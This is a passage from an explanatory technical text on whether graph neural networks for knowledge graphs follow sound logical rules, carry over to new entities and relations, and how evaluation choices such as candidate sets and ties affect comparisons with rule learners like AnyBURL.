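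When rules contain negation, adding a fact can remove an answer as well as create one, as Thapa and Staab (2026) point out in *Causal Explanations for Stratified Datalog*. Suppose a rule concludes that X has an independent employer if X works for Y and nobody owns Y. Adding the fact that a holding company owns Y removes that conclusion. According to *Stratified Negation in RDF Rules* (2026), aggregation, such as averaging, can have the same effect. Graph networks aggregate in every layer and usually have some negative weights, so they are not guaranteed to be monotonic, meaning that they may not keep every conclusion when facts are added.

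### A network that changes its answer

A one-layer network could decide who is a parent by adding 1 to a person's score for each child in the graph, subtracting 0.1 for each colleague, and predicting "parent" if the score is at least 0.5. Training could produce the negative weight if, for example, the data on people with many colleagues came from staff lists that leave out their children.

Ann has a child, Bob, so her score is 1 and the network classifies her as a parent. Adding five colleagues lowers her score to 0.5, which is still enough for that prediction. A sixth lowers it to 0.4, and the network no longer classifies her as a parent, although Bob is still in the graph. The rule "anyone with a child is a parent" is therefore unsound for this network.

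Requiring more children doesn't make the rule sound. "Anyone with two children is a parent" fails at 16 colleagues, and a rule that requires n children fails when there are more than 10n − 5 colleagues. The body of any rule is a finite list of facts, so it gives Ann a fixed score that enough colleagues can outweigh. No negation-free rule that concludes "parent" is therefore sound for this network. On a graph where few people have more than five colleagues, the network could still be right almost every time.

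### The same argument in an R-GCN

Morris and colleagues extended this argument to networks with several layers. Their version of the R-GCN adds a learned bias vector and sets the constants c in the update to 1, so it sums neighbours' contributions instead of averaging them. Each component of a vector is a *channel*, and each channel of the last layer stands for one thing the network can predict.

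A channel p of the last layer is *unbounded* if there are a starting vector y_0 of zeros and ones and a sequence of relations, one for each of the L layers, such that

y_1 = ReLU(W_1 y_0), y_2 = ReLU(W_2 y_1), …, and W_L y_(L−1) is negative in channel p.

Here W_1 is the first layer's matrix for the first relation in the sequence, W_2 is the second layer's matrix for the second relation, and so on. The calculation follows the signal a new node would send along a path of these relations. If the result is negative, the signal lowers the channel's value.

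To refute a rule whose conclusion is about Ann, Morris and colleagues start with a graph that contains only the facts in the rule's body. They add many new nodes with the starting vector y_0, link them all to another new node, and connect that node to Ann through a chain. In a two-layer network, that node, say Eve, links directly to Ann. Suppose each of the many new nodes adds 0.3 to a component of Eve's vector, and Ann's channel receives that component multiplied by −0.2. Each then lowers Ann's score by 0.06. If her score would otherwise be 4 and the threshold is 0.5, 58 such nodes leave her at 0.52 and 59 leave her at 0.46, below the threshold.

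In general, the negative contribution grows in proportion to the number of new nodes while everything else in Ann's score stays fixed, so adding enough nodes always stops the network from giving the rule's conclusion. The rule still gives it, because the body facts are still in the graph. This argument works for any body, so the network follows no negation-free rule with that head, not even the rule that someone is a parent if the graph already contains that fact.

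Checking every combination of starting vector and relation sequence would take too long, so Morris and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations for each network. A single negative result proves that a channel is unbounded, but a channel may still be unbounded if the search finds none.

### Known rules in WordNet and Freebase

Real knowledge graphs don't come with a list of true rules, so Morris and colleagues added known rules to them. They used the LogInfer framework, which picks relations from WN18RR (WordNet) or FB15k-237 (Freebase), applies rules of a chosen pattern to them and adds the conclusions to the graph. In the *hierarchy* pattern, one relation implies another, as *mother* implies *parent*. In the *symmetry* pattern, r(X, Y) implies r(Y, X). In the two "super-hierarchy" datasets, they added many more conclusions than in the others, to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.

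In the encoding that Morris and colleagues used, the network stores its predictions about pairs of entities in nodes. Every two entities that share a fact get one node for each order of the pair, such as (Carl, Ann) and (Ann, Carl). The node's vector has a 1 for each relation that the graph contains for the pair in that order. Edges connect the node to its two entities and to the reversed pair. After the last layer, the *uncle* channel of the node (Carl, Bob) determines whether the network predicts uncle(Carl, Bob). If no fact links Carl and Bob directly, this node doesn't exist and the network can't predict anything about them. The uncle rule is therefore unsound for any network that uses this encoding, whatever its weights. The added rules avoid this problem because the pairs in their conclusions already appear in their bodies.

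The test paired each true fact with a false copy that had a randomly chosen wrong relation, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Replacing an entity instead would have made the test too easy, because most random entity pairs have no node in the graph and the network rejects them automatically.

Morris and colleagues trained a two-layer R-GCN ten times on each dataset. Every output channel of every network was unbounded, so no negation-free rule, including the added ones, was sound. They then trained the same networks with *clamping*, which sets all negative weights to zero after each training step, making the network monotonic.

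| Dataset | R-GCN accuracy | Accuracy with clamping | Added rules sound with clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.87% | 98.75% | 100% |
| WordNet, symmetry | 98.95% | 100% | 100% |
| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.66% | 99.67% | 98% |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.21% | 97.47% | 54% |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.03% | 98.11% | 91% |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.87% | 99.67% | 52% |

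Two networks differ by 0.01 percentage points in accuracy on WordNet super-hierarchy, but the share of added rules they follow on all inputs is zero for one and nearly 100% for the other. Their accuracy on this test therefore doesn't show which network follows the rules.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to soundness among the clamped networks. On Freebase super-hierarchy they answered 99.67% of the questions correctly, yet about half of the added rules were unsound. A rule of this kind is unsound for a monotonic network only if the network fails to predict the head when given the body alone. If it still predicts the head in the full graph, other facts must contribute to the score. Some unsound rules may also have had too few conclusions in the test to affect accuracy.

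Clamping also helped on the standard benchmarks, which had no added rules. On a small dataset from NELL, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 91.9%. Part of that gain may be an artefact of how Morris and colleagues chose each network's threshold. Most of the validation questions they used concerned pairs without a node, which left few questions to determine the threshold. A poorly chosen threshold can greatly reduce a network's accuracy even when its scores are otherwise good.

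### Monotonic networks as Datalog programs

Clamping comes from an earlier paper, *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, in which Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues designed monotonic networks whose every prediction is also a logical inference in Datalog. Their networks take the maximum over neighbours, so only a limited number of neighbours can matter. Sums are harder to express as rules because any number of neighbours can contribute, while a rule involves only a fixed number of entities.

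Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, showed that sums don't make monotonic networks any more powerful than rules. Suppose each infected contact adds 0.2 to a person's score, and the network predicts flu from 0.5. Two contacts give 0.4 and three give 0.6. A fourth can't change the answer, because the score has already passed the threshold and nothing can bring it down again. The network is then equivalent to a single rule: X has flu if X has had contact with three different people who have flu. In general, the number of neighbours that can matter in a layer is at most

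(score needed − bias) / (smallest non-zero weight × smallest non-zero input),

rounded up. The smallest non-zero input is the least value above zero that the previous layer can produce for any graph whatever. Much of the proof consists of showing that such a value exists and that a program can compute it.

The resulting program gives exactly the same facts as the network on every dataset when its rules are applied only once. It therefore can't express *ancestor* for family trees of unlimited depth, which requires applying rules repeatedly. The program can also be very large. If the smallest input in the example were 0.05 instead of 1, up to 50 neighbours could matter, and the rules would need as many variables. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the extraction as possible in principle and leave a practical procedure to later work. Checking whether a given rule is sound is much easier, and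 the percentages in the table come from such checks.

### Data with exceptions

A monotonic network can't learn a rule that has exceptions. Morris and colleagues tested this on WordNet data that mixed hierarchy rules with rules of the form

t(X, Y) ← r(X, Y) and there is no Z with s(Y, Z),

the pattern of the independent employer. The false statements in the data included cases in which the exception applied, so a network that ignored the exceptions lost accuracy. Each relation served as the head of only one kind of rule. An ideal network would thus be monotonic in some output channels and not in others.

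To look for such a compromise, they also clamped selectively. After each pass through the data, they set the weights closest to zero, whether positive or negative, to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels was monotonic. A channel can be monotonic even if some weights behind it are negative, because a negative weight turns a value that can only fall into one that can only rise.

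| Training | Accuracy | Monotonic channels | Added negation-free rules that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one monotonic channel | 79.48% | 9% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.13% | 27% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.59% | 55% | 30% |
| All negative weights clamped | 66.87% | 100% | 52% |

Making just one of the eleven output channels monotonic lowered accuracy by almost ten points, and no setting gave both high accuracy and many sound rules. Removing small weights is a crude method, though, and these results don't rule out that another way of training could find the ideal network. On a second mixed dataset, the fully clamped network found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were right. Morris and colleagues conclude that it had learned the rules without their exceptions.

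The ordinary R-GCN's lack of sound rules is partly appropriate. If it has learned that ownership cancels independence, the rule "X has an independent employer if X works for Y" should be unsound for it. But the added hierarchy rules were also unsound for it, even though they have no exceptions.

### Scoring functions and averages

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover the R-GCN as Schlichtkrull and colleagues published it. Their network typically averages over neighbours instead of summing, and it predicts links by passing two entity vectors to DistMult, without using nodes for entity pairs. Two papers from 2025 deal with these differences, but only for networks without negative weights.

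*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* shows which scoring formulas are compatible with monotonicity. TransE is incompatible because raising a coordinate of the first entity's vector can move it either towards or away from the second entity. RotatE and ComplEx are incompatible for similar reasons. DistMult is compatible if its relation vectors have no negative components. RESCAL, which gives each relation a full matrix, is compatible if those matrices have no negative entries.

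Even then, soundness can have unwanted consequences. Because DistMult ignores the order of the two entities, if the uncle rule is sound for a network that uses it, the rule that makes Bob the uncle of Carl is sound as well. For networks that take the maximum over neighbours, there is a more general problem with any of these formulas. Such a network computes Carl's vector and Bob's vector separately, so the score can't depend on whether Carl's sister and Bob's mother are the same person. The paper proves that a path rule can be sound only if a broader rule without that connection is sound too, such as

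uncle(X, Z) ← brother(X, Y) ∧ mother(W, Z),

which makes every brother the uncle of everyone who has a mother. A network of this kind can follow the uncle rule on all inputs only by predicting many false uncles.

The trained networks in the same paper also had many sound rules that were absurd. On a small Freebase benchmark, monotonic networks with RESCAL reached 91.0% accuracy, yet a random sample of their sound rules includes one by which any official language of a country is its own county. Such a rule lowers accuracy only if the test includes facts about the counties of languages. The loss for clamped networks gave true facts 50 times the usual weight, which may have encouraged these rules. Ordinary networks with RESCAL scored only 58.8% on the same test but separated true from false facts much better on the validation data, so the comparison depends heavily on the measure used.

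Predicting too much can only raise the share of added rules that are sound, so this measure has the same weakness as rule recall. In one mixed WordNet dataset, all the added negation-free rules were sound for a model that used a small neural network called NAM as its scoring formula. But 487 of the 605 possible rules with one condition were also sound, and accuracy was 60%. On the NELL benchmark, a similar network made 970 of 980 such rules sound, and its accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing.

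Averaging causes a different problem, because irrelevant neighbours can dilute any relevant one. Morris and Horrocks proved that, as a result, sound negation-free rules for averaging networks without negative weights reduce to very simple ones. On a university dataset where the task is to label entities, their trained networks were 91.5% accurate, but an average of two sound rules per network had no conditions at all, including one under which everything is a publication.

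Morris and Horrocks trace this rule to the fact that publications in the data have no incoming links. Because the network has no negative weights, further information can never lower a score, so if it labels an entity with no incoming information as a publication, it must label every other entity as one too. On the small Freebase benchmark there were 29 such rules on average, including one that makes any two linked entities siblings. Finding these rules is useful because the accuracy figures don't reveal them.

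### Is soundness too strict?

Soundness covers every possible graph, most of which will never occur. If each colleague in the parent example subtracted 0.001 instead of 0.1, it would take 501 colleagues to cancel the prediction about Ann. The proof applies equally to both networks, because any negative signal, however weak, makes a channel unbounded. Ordinary training leaves positive and negative weights throughout a network's matrices, so 1,000 random combinations would very likely include a negative signal for every channel. A finding of "no sound rules" is therefore nearly what one should expect from any unconstrained R-GCN, and it doesn't distinguish a network that fails after six irrelevant facts from one that fails only after a million.

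Still, large numbers of irrelevant facts are common in real graphs. A country in Freebase can take part in thousands. In Sinha and colleagues' tests on family stories, a few extra facts halved the accuracy of a GAT. The Freebase results in the first table also suggest that negative weights lowered accuracy on ordinary test questions, since accuracy rose by about five points on the hierarchy data when clamping removed them. Clamping may have helped in another way, such as by limiting how closely the network could fit its training data. But if the unconstrained networks had failed only on bizarre graphs, clamping would have had little to improve.

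The strictness of the definition matters most for the encoding with pair nodes. Morris and Horrocks trained averaging networks without negative weights on the WordNet symmetry data. These networks reached 100% accuracy but had almost no sound rules, an average of 0.4 per network. Summing networks without negative weights also reached 100% on this data, and all their added rules were sound. It looks as if only the summing networks had learned symmetry.

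However, the theorem for averaging networks relies on graphs in which a node has many neighbours of the same type. A pair has exactly one reversed pair, and the average over one neighbour is just that neighbour's value. An averaging network could therefore apply "r(X, Y) implies r(Y, X)" correctly to every graph the encoding can produce, even though the rule is unsound for the network on arbitrary graphs. The perfect accuracy is consistent with this. The same caution applies to unbounded channels, because a counterexample that needs 59 reversed copies of one pair can't come from any real dataset. But an entity can take part in any number of facts, so many channels probably have realistic counterexamples too.

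Morris and colleagues plan to study relaxed definitions of soundness. One option is to require a rule to be correct only on graphs within some limit. "Anyone with a child is a parent" is correct for the network in the example on every graph where nobody has more than five colleagues, and real data can be checked against that limit. Morris and Horrocks already put similar limits inside the rules they use to explain single predictions. Each rule describes an entity's surroundings and caps the number of its neighbours, so that extra neighbours cannot dilute the relevant ones. These rules are sound on any graph, but they are long. They had 25 conditions on average for the university data, and one had 1,914.

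Researchers could also report how many added facts it takes to overturn a conclusion, which would distinguish the network that fails at six colleagues from the one that fails at 501. This number may be hard to compute. Thapa and Staab studied how robust the answers of rule programs with negation are to added and deleted facts, and proved that the problem is NP-complete even for fixed programs without recursion.

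## Does what was learned carry over to new entities and new relations?

A path rule without constants mentions no specific entities, so it applies automatically to new ones. Teru and colleagues give the example of a rule that people live where their spouses live, learned from a graph about the Los Angeles Lakers. Applied to a second graph that shares no entities with the first, the rule predicts that Stephen Curry lives in California.

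However, the rule's confidence was calculated from the old graph. If more couples in the new graph live apart, the rule still applies but is right less often.

### Graphs with no shared entities

To test transfer to new entities, Teru and colleagues made four pairs of graphs, v1 to v4, from each of FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995. For each training graph, they picked random starting entities and collected everything within a few hops of them. They then deleted the collected entities from the original graph and repeated the procedure on what was left to get the test graph. Every relation in the test graph also occurs in the training graph. The v1 pair from FB15k-237 is small, with 4,245 training facts about 1,594 entities. A model learns from the training graph, then receives most of the facts in the test graph and has to predict a hidden tenth.

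GraIL had a higher Hits@10 than RuleN, a path-rule miner from 2018, on 11 of the 12 pairs. The margin was large on Freebase v1 (.64 to .50) and small on WordNet v1 (.82 to .81). Teru and colleagues conclude that GraIL learns path rules and more complex patterns as well. They prove that, for a given path rule, some setting of GraIL's weights gives a non-zero score exactly when the rule's body holds. The proof is about what GraIL can represent, and the Hits@10 results don't show which patterns it used.

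A network without entity vectors, such as GraIL, can still learn patterns that don't carry over to new entities. GraIL normally receives only the nodes on paths between the two queried entities. When Teru and colleagues gave it all nearby nodes in a control experiment, it separated true from false training facts almost perfectly, but its score on new entities fell from 91.7 to 84.3 out of 100 on Freebase v3.

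The Hits@10 figures are also inflated, because Teru and colleagues ranked each right answer against only 50 random entities. When Anil and colleagues ranked it against every entity in the test graph, NBFNet's Hits@10 on Freebase v1 dropped from .85 to .62.

### Why AnyBURL fell behind NBFNet

If rules transfer so easily, a rule learner should do well on these graphs. Yet Anil and colleagues measured an MRR of .355 for AnyBURL on Freebase v1, against .454 for NBFNet, and .391 against .702 on WordNet v1. They suspected two causes that have nothing to do with the quality of the rules:

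- AnyBURL gives a confidence of zero to every candidate that no rule supports, so it doesn't rank these candidates at all. The evaluation puts them at the bottom in random order.
- AnyBURL relies on the best rule for each supported candidate, so ten moderately good reasons count for hardly more than one.

To test the first explanation, Anil and colleagues had NBFNet rank the unsupported candidates but kept them all below the supported ones. To test the second, they took the five most confident rule applications for each supported candidate and built a small graph from the facts those applications used. An R-GCN, or a related network called CompGCN, then scored each graph. The network therefore only has to weigh evidence AnyBURL has already found, including whether two rules rely on the same facts. The table shows the MRR for some of the combinations, averaged over five runs.

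| Supported candidates ranked by | Unsupported candidates ranked by | Freebase v1 | WordNet v1 | NELL v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule (AnyBURL) | Random order | .355 | .391 | .391 |
| Noisy-or | Random order | .342 | .573 | .310 |
| CompGCN | Random order | .370 | .681 | .347 |
| Best rule | NBFNet | .429 | .395 | .455 |
| CompGCN | NBFNet | .444 | .685 | .412 |
| NBFNet | NBFNet | .468 | .725 | .483 |
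| NBFNet for all candidates together | | .454 | .702 | .452 |

Fixing both faults brings AnyBURL close to NBFNet on the first two graphs, but for a different reason on each. On WordNet, AnyBURL's rules were already good enough, and nearly all of the gain comes from combining their evidence better. AnyBURL already had the right answer in its top ten for 76% of the questions but ranked it first for only 23%. A single rule is weak evidence on this graph, but several together are much stronger.

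On Freebase, using NBFNet to rank the candidates that no rule supports closes three quarters of the gap. This is weaker evidence for the rules, because the combined system gets close to NBFNet partly by using it. The version that uses only rules and CompGCN reaches .370. Anil and colleagues ran AnyBURL for ten seconds and allowed rule bodies of up to four facts, so a longer search might have found support for some of the missing answers.

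On NELL v3, CompGCN made the ranking worse. NELL's facts come from web text, and many are wrong or vague. In one of Anil and colleagues' examples, the evidence that tigers are wild animals includes a path in which wild animals prey on tigers, which does not support the claim. With so much bad evidence, relying on the single best rule is safer than adding up the evidence from all the rules.

### Spurious correlations or something else?

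The most surprising result is in the second-to-last row of the table, where AnyBURL only divides the candidates into supported and unsupported ones, and NBFNet ranks the candidates within each group. This beat NBFNet alone in MRR on all 12 pairs of graphs. Since the split can only help by moving correct answers above unsupported candidates that NBFNet had ranked higher, Anil and colleagues conclude that NBFNet tends to learn *spurious correlations*, patterns that hold in the training graph by accident. The gain was largest on NELL, where noise makes accidental patterns more common. GraIL's poor results when it received all nearby nodes also support this conclusion, because NBFNet too uses facts that lie on no path between the two entities.

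However, the experiment doesn't rule out at least two other explanations. The first is that combining two different models often helps, whatever is wrong with either. Teru and colleagues combined the scores of TransE and GraIL on the full WN18RR graph and got 94.3 out of 100, compared with 93.7 for TransE and 90.9 for GraIL. That gain isn't evidence that TransE had learned spurious correlations. The second is that NBFNet may have made random errors because it trained on only a few thousand facts. Averaging several NBFNets trained from different starting weights would reduce such errors but leave any accidental pattern that all of them had learned. If averaging gave the same gain as the split, random error would be the better explanation. Anil and colleagues don't report this comparison.

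The split may instead work mainly as a filter for distance. A candidate with a supporting rule must lie within four hops of the queried entity, and in these datasets closeness alone is a strong clue to the answer. In *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang (2024) ranked candidates by *personalised PageRank*, which measures how often a random walk that keeps jumping back to its starting point ends at each entity. The method learns nothing and ignores relations, so it ranks candidates for Carl's nephew and for his employer in the same order. It still reached a Hits@10 of .771 on WordNet v1 and .412 on Freebase v1, while AnyBURL scored .762 and .436 in Anil and colleagues' tests.

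Shomer and colleagues trace the clue to how the graphs were cut, since deleting the training entities removes many connections among the remaining ones. The right answer usually stays close to the queried entity because several short paths connect them, while wrong candidates end up farther away. On the full FB15k-237, the same method has a Hits@10 of only .027. Testing whether the rules' content matters for the split would require dividing the candidates by distance instead and checking whether the gain disappears.

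Shomer and colleagues also built new datasets by partitioning graphs into parts with many links inside them and few between them, which keeps distances close to those in the original graphs. NBFNet clearly does more than measure closeness on two test graphs from HetioNet, a public graph of drugs, genes and diseases, where it scored .728 and .772 and PageRank scored .032 and .022. Neural-LP averaged about .11 there but varied greatly between runs because training sometimes failed. On the new WordNet graphs, PageRank scored .45, down from .66 on the old ones, and NBFNet scored .53, down from .72. NBFNet's lead over PageRank is small on WordNet, so only the HetioNet result is good evidence that it has learned something about relations that holds for new entities.

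Rules can also supplement a network when it makes predictions about new entities. *RAHC* (2026) describes a system for data on how to synthesise materials. Adding rules mined from the training graph raised the system's MRR from .338 to .373 on validation questions about new materials or experiments.

### When the relations are new too

Suppose the new graph labels its relations in Spanish, so that Bob's *madre* is Ann, Ann's *hermano* is Carl, and Carl is Bob's *tío*. The uncle rule is still true, but its body matches nothing until somebody translates it. NBFNet has the same problem because it stores vectors for the old relations but none for *hermano*.

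A *knowledge graph foundation model* is a network that people train once and then use on other graphs, whatever their entities and relations. Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, built one called ULTRA, which describes relations by how they connect to each other. It answers a question in three steps:

1. It turns the new graph into a *graph of relations*, with one node for each relation. Four kinds of arrow record which relations share entities. For example, Ann is the second entity of an *hermano* fact and the first of a *madre* fact, so one kind of arrow leads from *hermano* to *madre*. The other kinds stand for a shared first entity, a shared second entity and the reverse of the first kind.
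2. It marks the relation in the question with a vector of ones and all others with zeros, then passes messages over this graph. Each relation ends up with a vector that describes its position relative to the one in the question.
3. It runs an NBFNet on the original graph, using these vectors instead of stored ones.

ULTRA learns its layer weights and a vector for each of the four kinds of edge between relations, but nothing about any particular relation. So it gives the same result for a Spanish graph and an English graph if they contain the same facts.

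The four kinds of arrow don't record whether three facts close a triangle, which the uncle rule needs. Carl is the first entity in both the *brother* and *uncle* facts, and Bob is the second entity in both the *mother* and *uncle* facts, so *uncle* is linked to both relations. But some brothers are also fathers, and people with a mother have a father too, so *father* has the same two links. In the graph of relations, *brother*, *mother* and *uncle* are therefore connected in the same way as *brother*, *mother* and *father*. To learn which relation "brother, mother" leads to, ULTRA would have to use the known uncles in the new graph during its third step. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) proposes building the graph of relations from larger patterns too. A pattern for three facts that close a triangle would separate the two cases, since a mother's brother is normally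 not her child's father.

Galkin and colleagues trained ULTRA on FB15k-237, WN18RR and CoDEx-Medium (a graph from Wikidata) and tested it on 57 graphs. In their main comparison, ULTRA averaged an MRR of .395 without training on the test graphs, while the best published models, each trained on the graph it was tested on, averaged .344. So ULTRA had learned something that doesn't depend on the names of entities or relations.

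Some of those graphs are not entirely new to ULTRA. *QORH* (2026) points out that the usual inductive benchmarks are pieces of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which ULTRA trained on. Shomer and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by retraining ULTRA without the source of each of their new test graphs. Hits@10 fell by at most about five points, from .504 to .457, and rose slightly on one graph. Overlap therefore explains only a small part of ULTRA's success.

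In the same tests, ULTRA did about as well as the best specially trained model when only the entities were new, and usually much better when up to 63% of the relations were also new. On the two Freebase graphs with new relations, it scored .70 and .65, compared with .28 and .33 for the best of the others. But ULTRA was trained on three graphs with more than 270,000 facts in total, while the others were trained on a single graph of 45,597 facts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the graph of relations and how much from the additional data.

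### Like and dislike

A model that describes relations only by their position in the graph can't distinguish two relations in the same position. *FLOCK* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of *Star Wars* characters who like or dislike each other. If swapping the two relations leaves the shape of the graph unchanged, ULTRA has to give both the same vector. It then can't distinguish two people who both like a third person from two people who disagree about that person, one liking and the other disliking them. Further training on this graph would not help, because the limit is in the model's design.

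Flock takes random walks through the graph and replaces entity names with numbers and relation names with letters, in order of appearance. If two people like the same person, the walk reads "1, α, 2, reversed α, 3". If they disagree about that person, the second relation gets a new letter, β. A sequence network processes many such walks and combines the results. Flock cannot determine which of the two relations means *like*, but it can detect whether two facts use the same relation.

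Kim and colleagues built PETALS, a set of 220 small graphs in which the answer depends on this difference. ULTRA and two similar models got 50%, the same as guessing, and Flock got 100%. Each model was tested on the graphs it was trained on, so the results show what Flock can represent, not whether what it learned carries over to new graphs.

On 54 ordinary graphs, without further training, the average MRR was .391 for Flock, .366 for ULTRA and .390 for TRIX, an extension of ULTRA that also fails on PETALS. Flock's advantage on PETALS therefore barely shows in the average. Its advantage is much clearer on Metafam, a dataset with deliberately conflicting relations, where its MRR was about twice ULTRA's and 40% above TRIX's. It is also clear in naming the relation between two entities, where, after further training on each graph, Flock ranked the right relation first in 85% of cases and TRIX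 in 71%. Flock has a weakness on large graphs because its walks may never reach the right answer.

Relation names could also help a model tell *like* from *dislike*. *SEMMA* (2025) combines structural information with vectors for the words in those names. When such a model succeeds on a new graph, part of what it carries over may come from general text rather than from its training graphs. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) instead uses structure alone and changes how the graph represents relations so that ordinary graph networks can handle new relations.

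### Many sets of known rules

It is hard to say what ULTRA or Flock carries over, because nobody knows all the true rules behind these graphs. The rules are known in GraphLog, whose 57 worlds share 20 relations and draw on 76 rules. Sinha and colleagues trained several versions of E-GAT and R-GCN on groups of these worlds. Some store a vector for each relation, while others use an additional network to compute the vectors from the world's graph.

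Sinha and colleagues first trained each model on eight worlds at once and tested it on three. They report that a mixture of similar and dissimilar worlds gave better results than similar worlds alone. With the mixture, R-GCN's accuracy rose by about three points in every version, but the best E-GAT stayed at .534 and the E-GAT with stored vectors fell from .507 to .500. All these differences are smaller than the spreads of .07 to .11. Accuracy rose with the number of training worlds up to 20 and then fell, which they attribute to the networks' limited capacity.

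They then tested trained models on a world held back from training. Without further training, accuracy fell as the new world shared fewer rules with the old ones. This would be expected if the networks had learned the particular rules of their training worlds, or shortcuts specific to those worlds. After further training on the new world, models were more accurate when the earlier worlds had been less similar to it. So training on other rules can make new ones easier to learn, even when the old rules no longer apply. This differs from the transfer of the uncle rule, which applies to a new family without further training.

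Sinha and colleagues trained each model on one world after another and kept testing it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier worlds dropped quickly, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. The forgetting was worse when training went from easy worlds to hard ones.

The worlds don't require a learner to forget old rules. No two of the 76 rules have the same body, so a learner with a table could add each new world's rules without overwriting any old ones, though the larger table might sometimes change the answer for a long path. A network doesn't store each rule separately, and training on a new world changes weights that the old rules also depend on.

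Forgetting was milder when the worlds shared the part of the model that computes relation vectors and each had its own part for combining them. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the shared part learns something useful in every world. Forgetting may also have been milder because later training can't overwrite a part that belongs to one world. Sharing the combining part and giving each world its own relation vectors did not reduce forgetting, which suggests that much of what is specific to a world is in how the network combines relations.

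Sinha and colleagues didn't test rule learners this way, and storing rules in an explicit table doesn't guarantee that a model will keep them. R5, for example, deletes rules that go unused for long. If it trained on one world after another, it could lose correct rules from the early worlds because the later worlds didn't use them.

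## Why is it hard to compare the two kinds fairly?

*Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Meilicke, Fink and colleagues, 2018) compared the rule learner RuleN with three embedding-based models on FB15k-237. RuleN had an MRR of .260, and RESCAL, one of the three, had .25. *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion* (Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt, 2021) reported the opposite order on the same dataset, with .355 for RESCAL and .332 for the rule learner AnyBURL. RESCAL's scoring formula was the same in both papers, but its training had improved.

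Which of two models scores better can depend on tuning, the task, where the figures come from, which candidates are ranked, how ties are handled and how the test facts were chosen.

### Naming relations and ranking entities

R5 predicts the relation between two given entities, whereas AnyBURL ranks entities for a given relation. To answer uncle(?, Bob), R5 would have to shorten the paths from every person in the graph to Bob, and it would still have no way to rank the people it classified as uncles. For this reason, Lu and colleagues did not test R5 on link prediction, so there is no R5 score on FB15k-237 to compare with AnyBURL's. They suggest that a system for link prediction should decide directly whether the given relation holds between two entities, and they leave such a version of R5 to future work.

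The opposite test, running AnyBURL on CLUTRR's ten-hop chains, would be no fairer to AnyBURL. It doesn't draw further inferences from the facts it has inferred, so its results would mostly reflect the maximum rule length it was given.

Researchers can turn a link predictor into a relation classifier by scoring every relation for the same pair of entities, but the model's training may not suit the new task. For instance, NBFNet scored zero on NoRA until Das and colleagues changed its loss function. Das and colleagues say that models of both kinds tend to do badly on tasks they weren't designed for. An unsuitable loss function is one possible reason.

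### Where the figures come from

Lu and colleagues copied all the CLUTRR scores except R5's from the paper that introduced CTP. For GraphLog, they reran CTP with its public code but copied the scores of E-GAT and R-GCN from the GraphLog paper. Copying scores saves computation, but it gave them no control over how much effort went into the competing models.

The R5 experiments also covered only ten of GraphLog's 57 worlds, five chosen at random from those whose paths average fewer than four hops and five from the rest. Graph networks do badly in the worlds with short paths, and E-GAT averages .52 over the ten, compared with .61 over all 57. The choice of worlds therefore probably exaggerates R5's lead, but it can't explain most of that lead, because R5 averages .80 on the ten.

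### Which questions and which candidates

Two papers can use the same dataset and still test on different facts. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, removed 210 of the 3,134 test facts in WN18RR because they contain entities that never occur in the training data. A model with entity vectors can score almost nothing on such facts, so removing them should multiply its MRR by 3,134/2,924, or about 1.07. Multiplying the 2021 scores of ComplEx, RESCAL and TransE (.475, .467 and .228) by this factor gives .509, .501 and .244, and Méroué and colleagues report .51, .50 and .24. The models evidently performed the same in both papers, although their published scores differ by up to .035.

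Teru and colleagues' inductive datasets have a similar problem. Their test graphs come with two sets of hidden facts, one for testing and one that some papers call a validation set. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) points out that the published scores of two graph networks, RED-GNN and A*Net, cover both sets together. On the smallest Freebase graph, that makes 411 test facts instead of 205.

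The choice of candidate answers matters even more than the choice of questions. Most later papers on inductive link prediction followed Teru and colleagues in ranking the correct answer against 50 random entities. For a question such as "who is John married to?", most of those entities are things like cities, currencies or languages, not people. A model can then do well by picking out the people, without using any information about John.

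Ott and colleagues built a baseline that only guesses what type of entity fits the question, using learned rules such as "anything that is the capital of something has a location." Its rules ignore the entity named in the question, so it suggests the same people as spouses for John and for Paul. With random candidates, the baseline had an average Hits@10 of .938 on the four Freebase graphs, higher than any of the 13 published methods they compared it with. When it had to rank all entities, its score fell to .300.

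The change of protocol also reversed the order of AnyBURL, a rule learner, and NodePiece, a vector model that describes each entity mainly by the relations it takes part in. With random candidates, NodePiece had a Hits@10 of .926, against .753 for AnyBURL. With all entities as candidates, NodePiece scored .450 and AnyBURL .584. NBFNet was ahead of AnyBURL under both protocols, so the larger list of candidates doesn't favour rule learners in general, but it does reveal which models have learned little beyond entity types.

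GraIL and its successors are too slow to rank every entity in the larger graphs. On the third Freebase graph, GraIL needed ten hours. For such models, Ott and colleagues provide 50 candidates of a suitable type for each question, so a model answering a question about an indie rock band chooses from a list of other bands and singers. NodePiece trails AnyBURL on these lists too, by seven points.

### Ties and zero scores

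Rule learners often give several candidates the same score, either because the same rule supports them all or because no rule supports any of them, so they all score zero. Scores alone cannot rank tied candidates, so researchers must choose a convention for ranking them.

Suppose a graph contains 1,000 people, Carl is the right answer to uncle(?, Bob), and the rules support four candidates, all with equal scores. Carl may be one of those four or one of the 996 people with a score of zero. The table shows the query's contribution to the MRR in each case under four ranking conventions.

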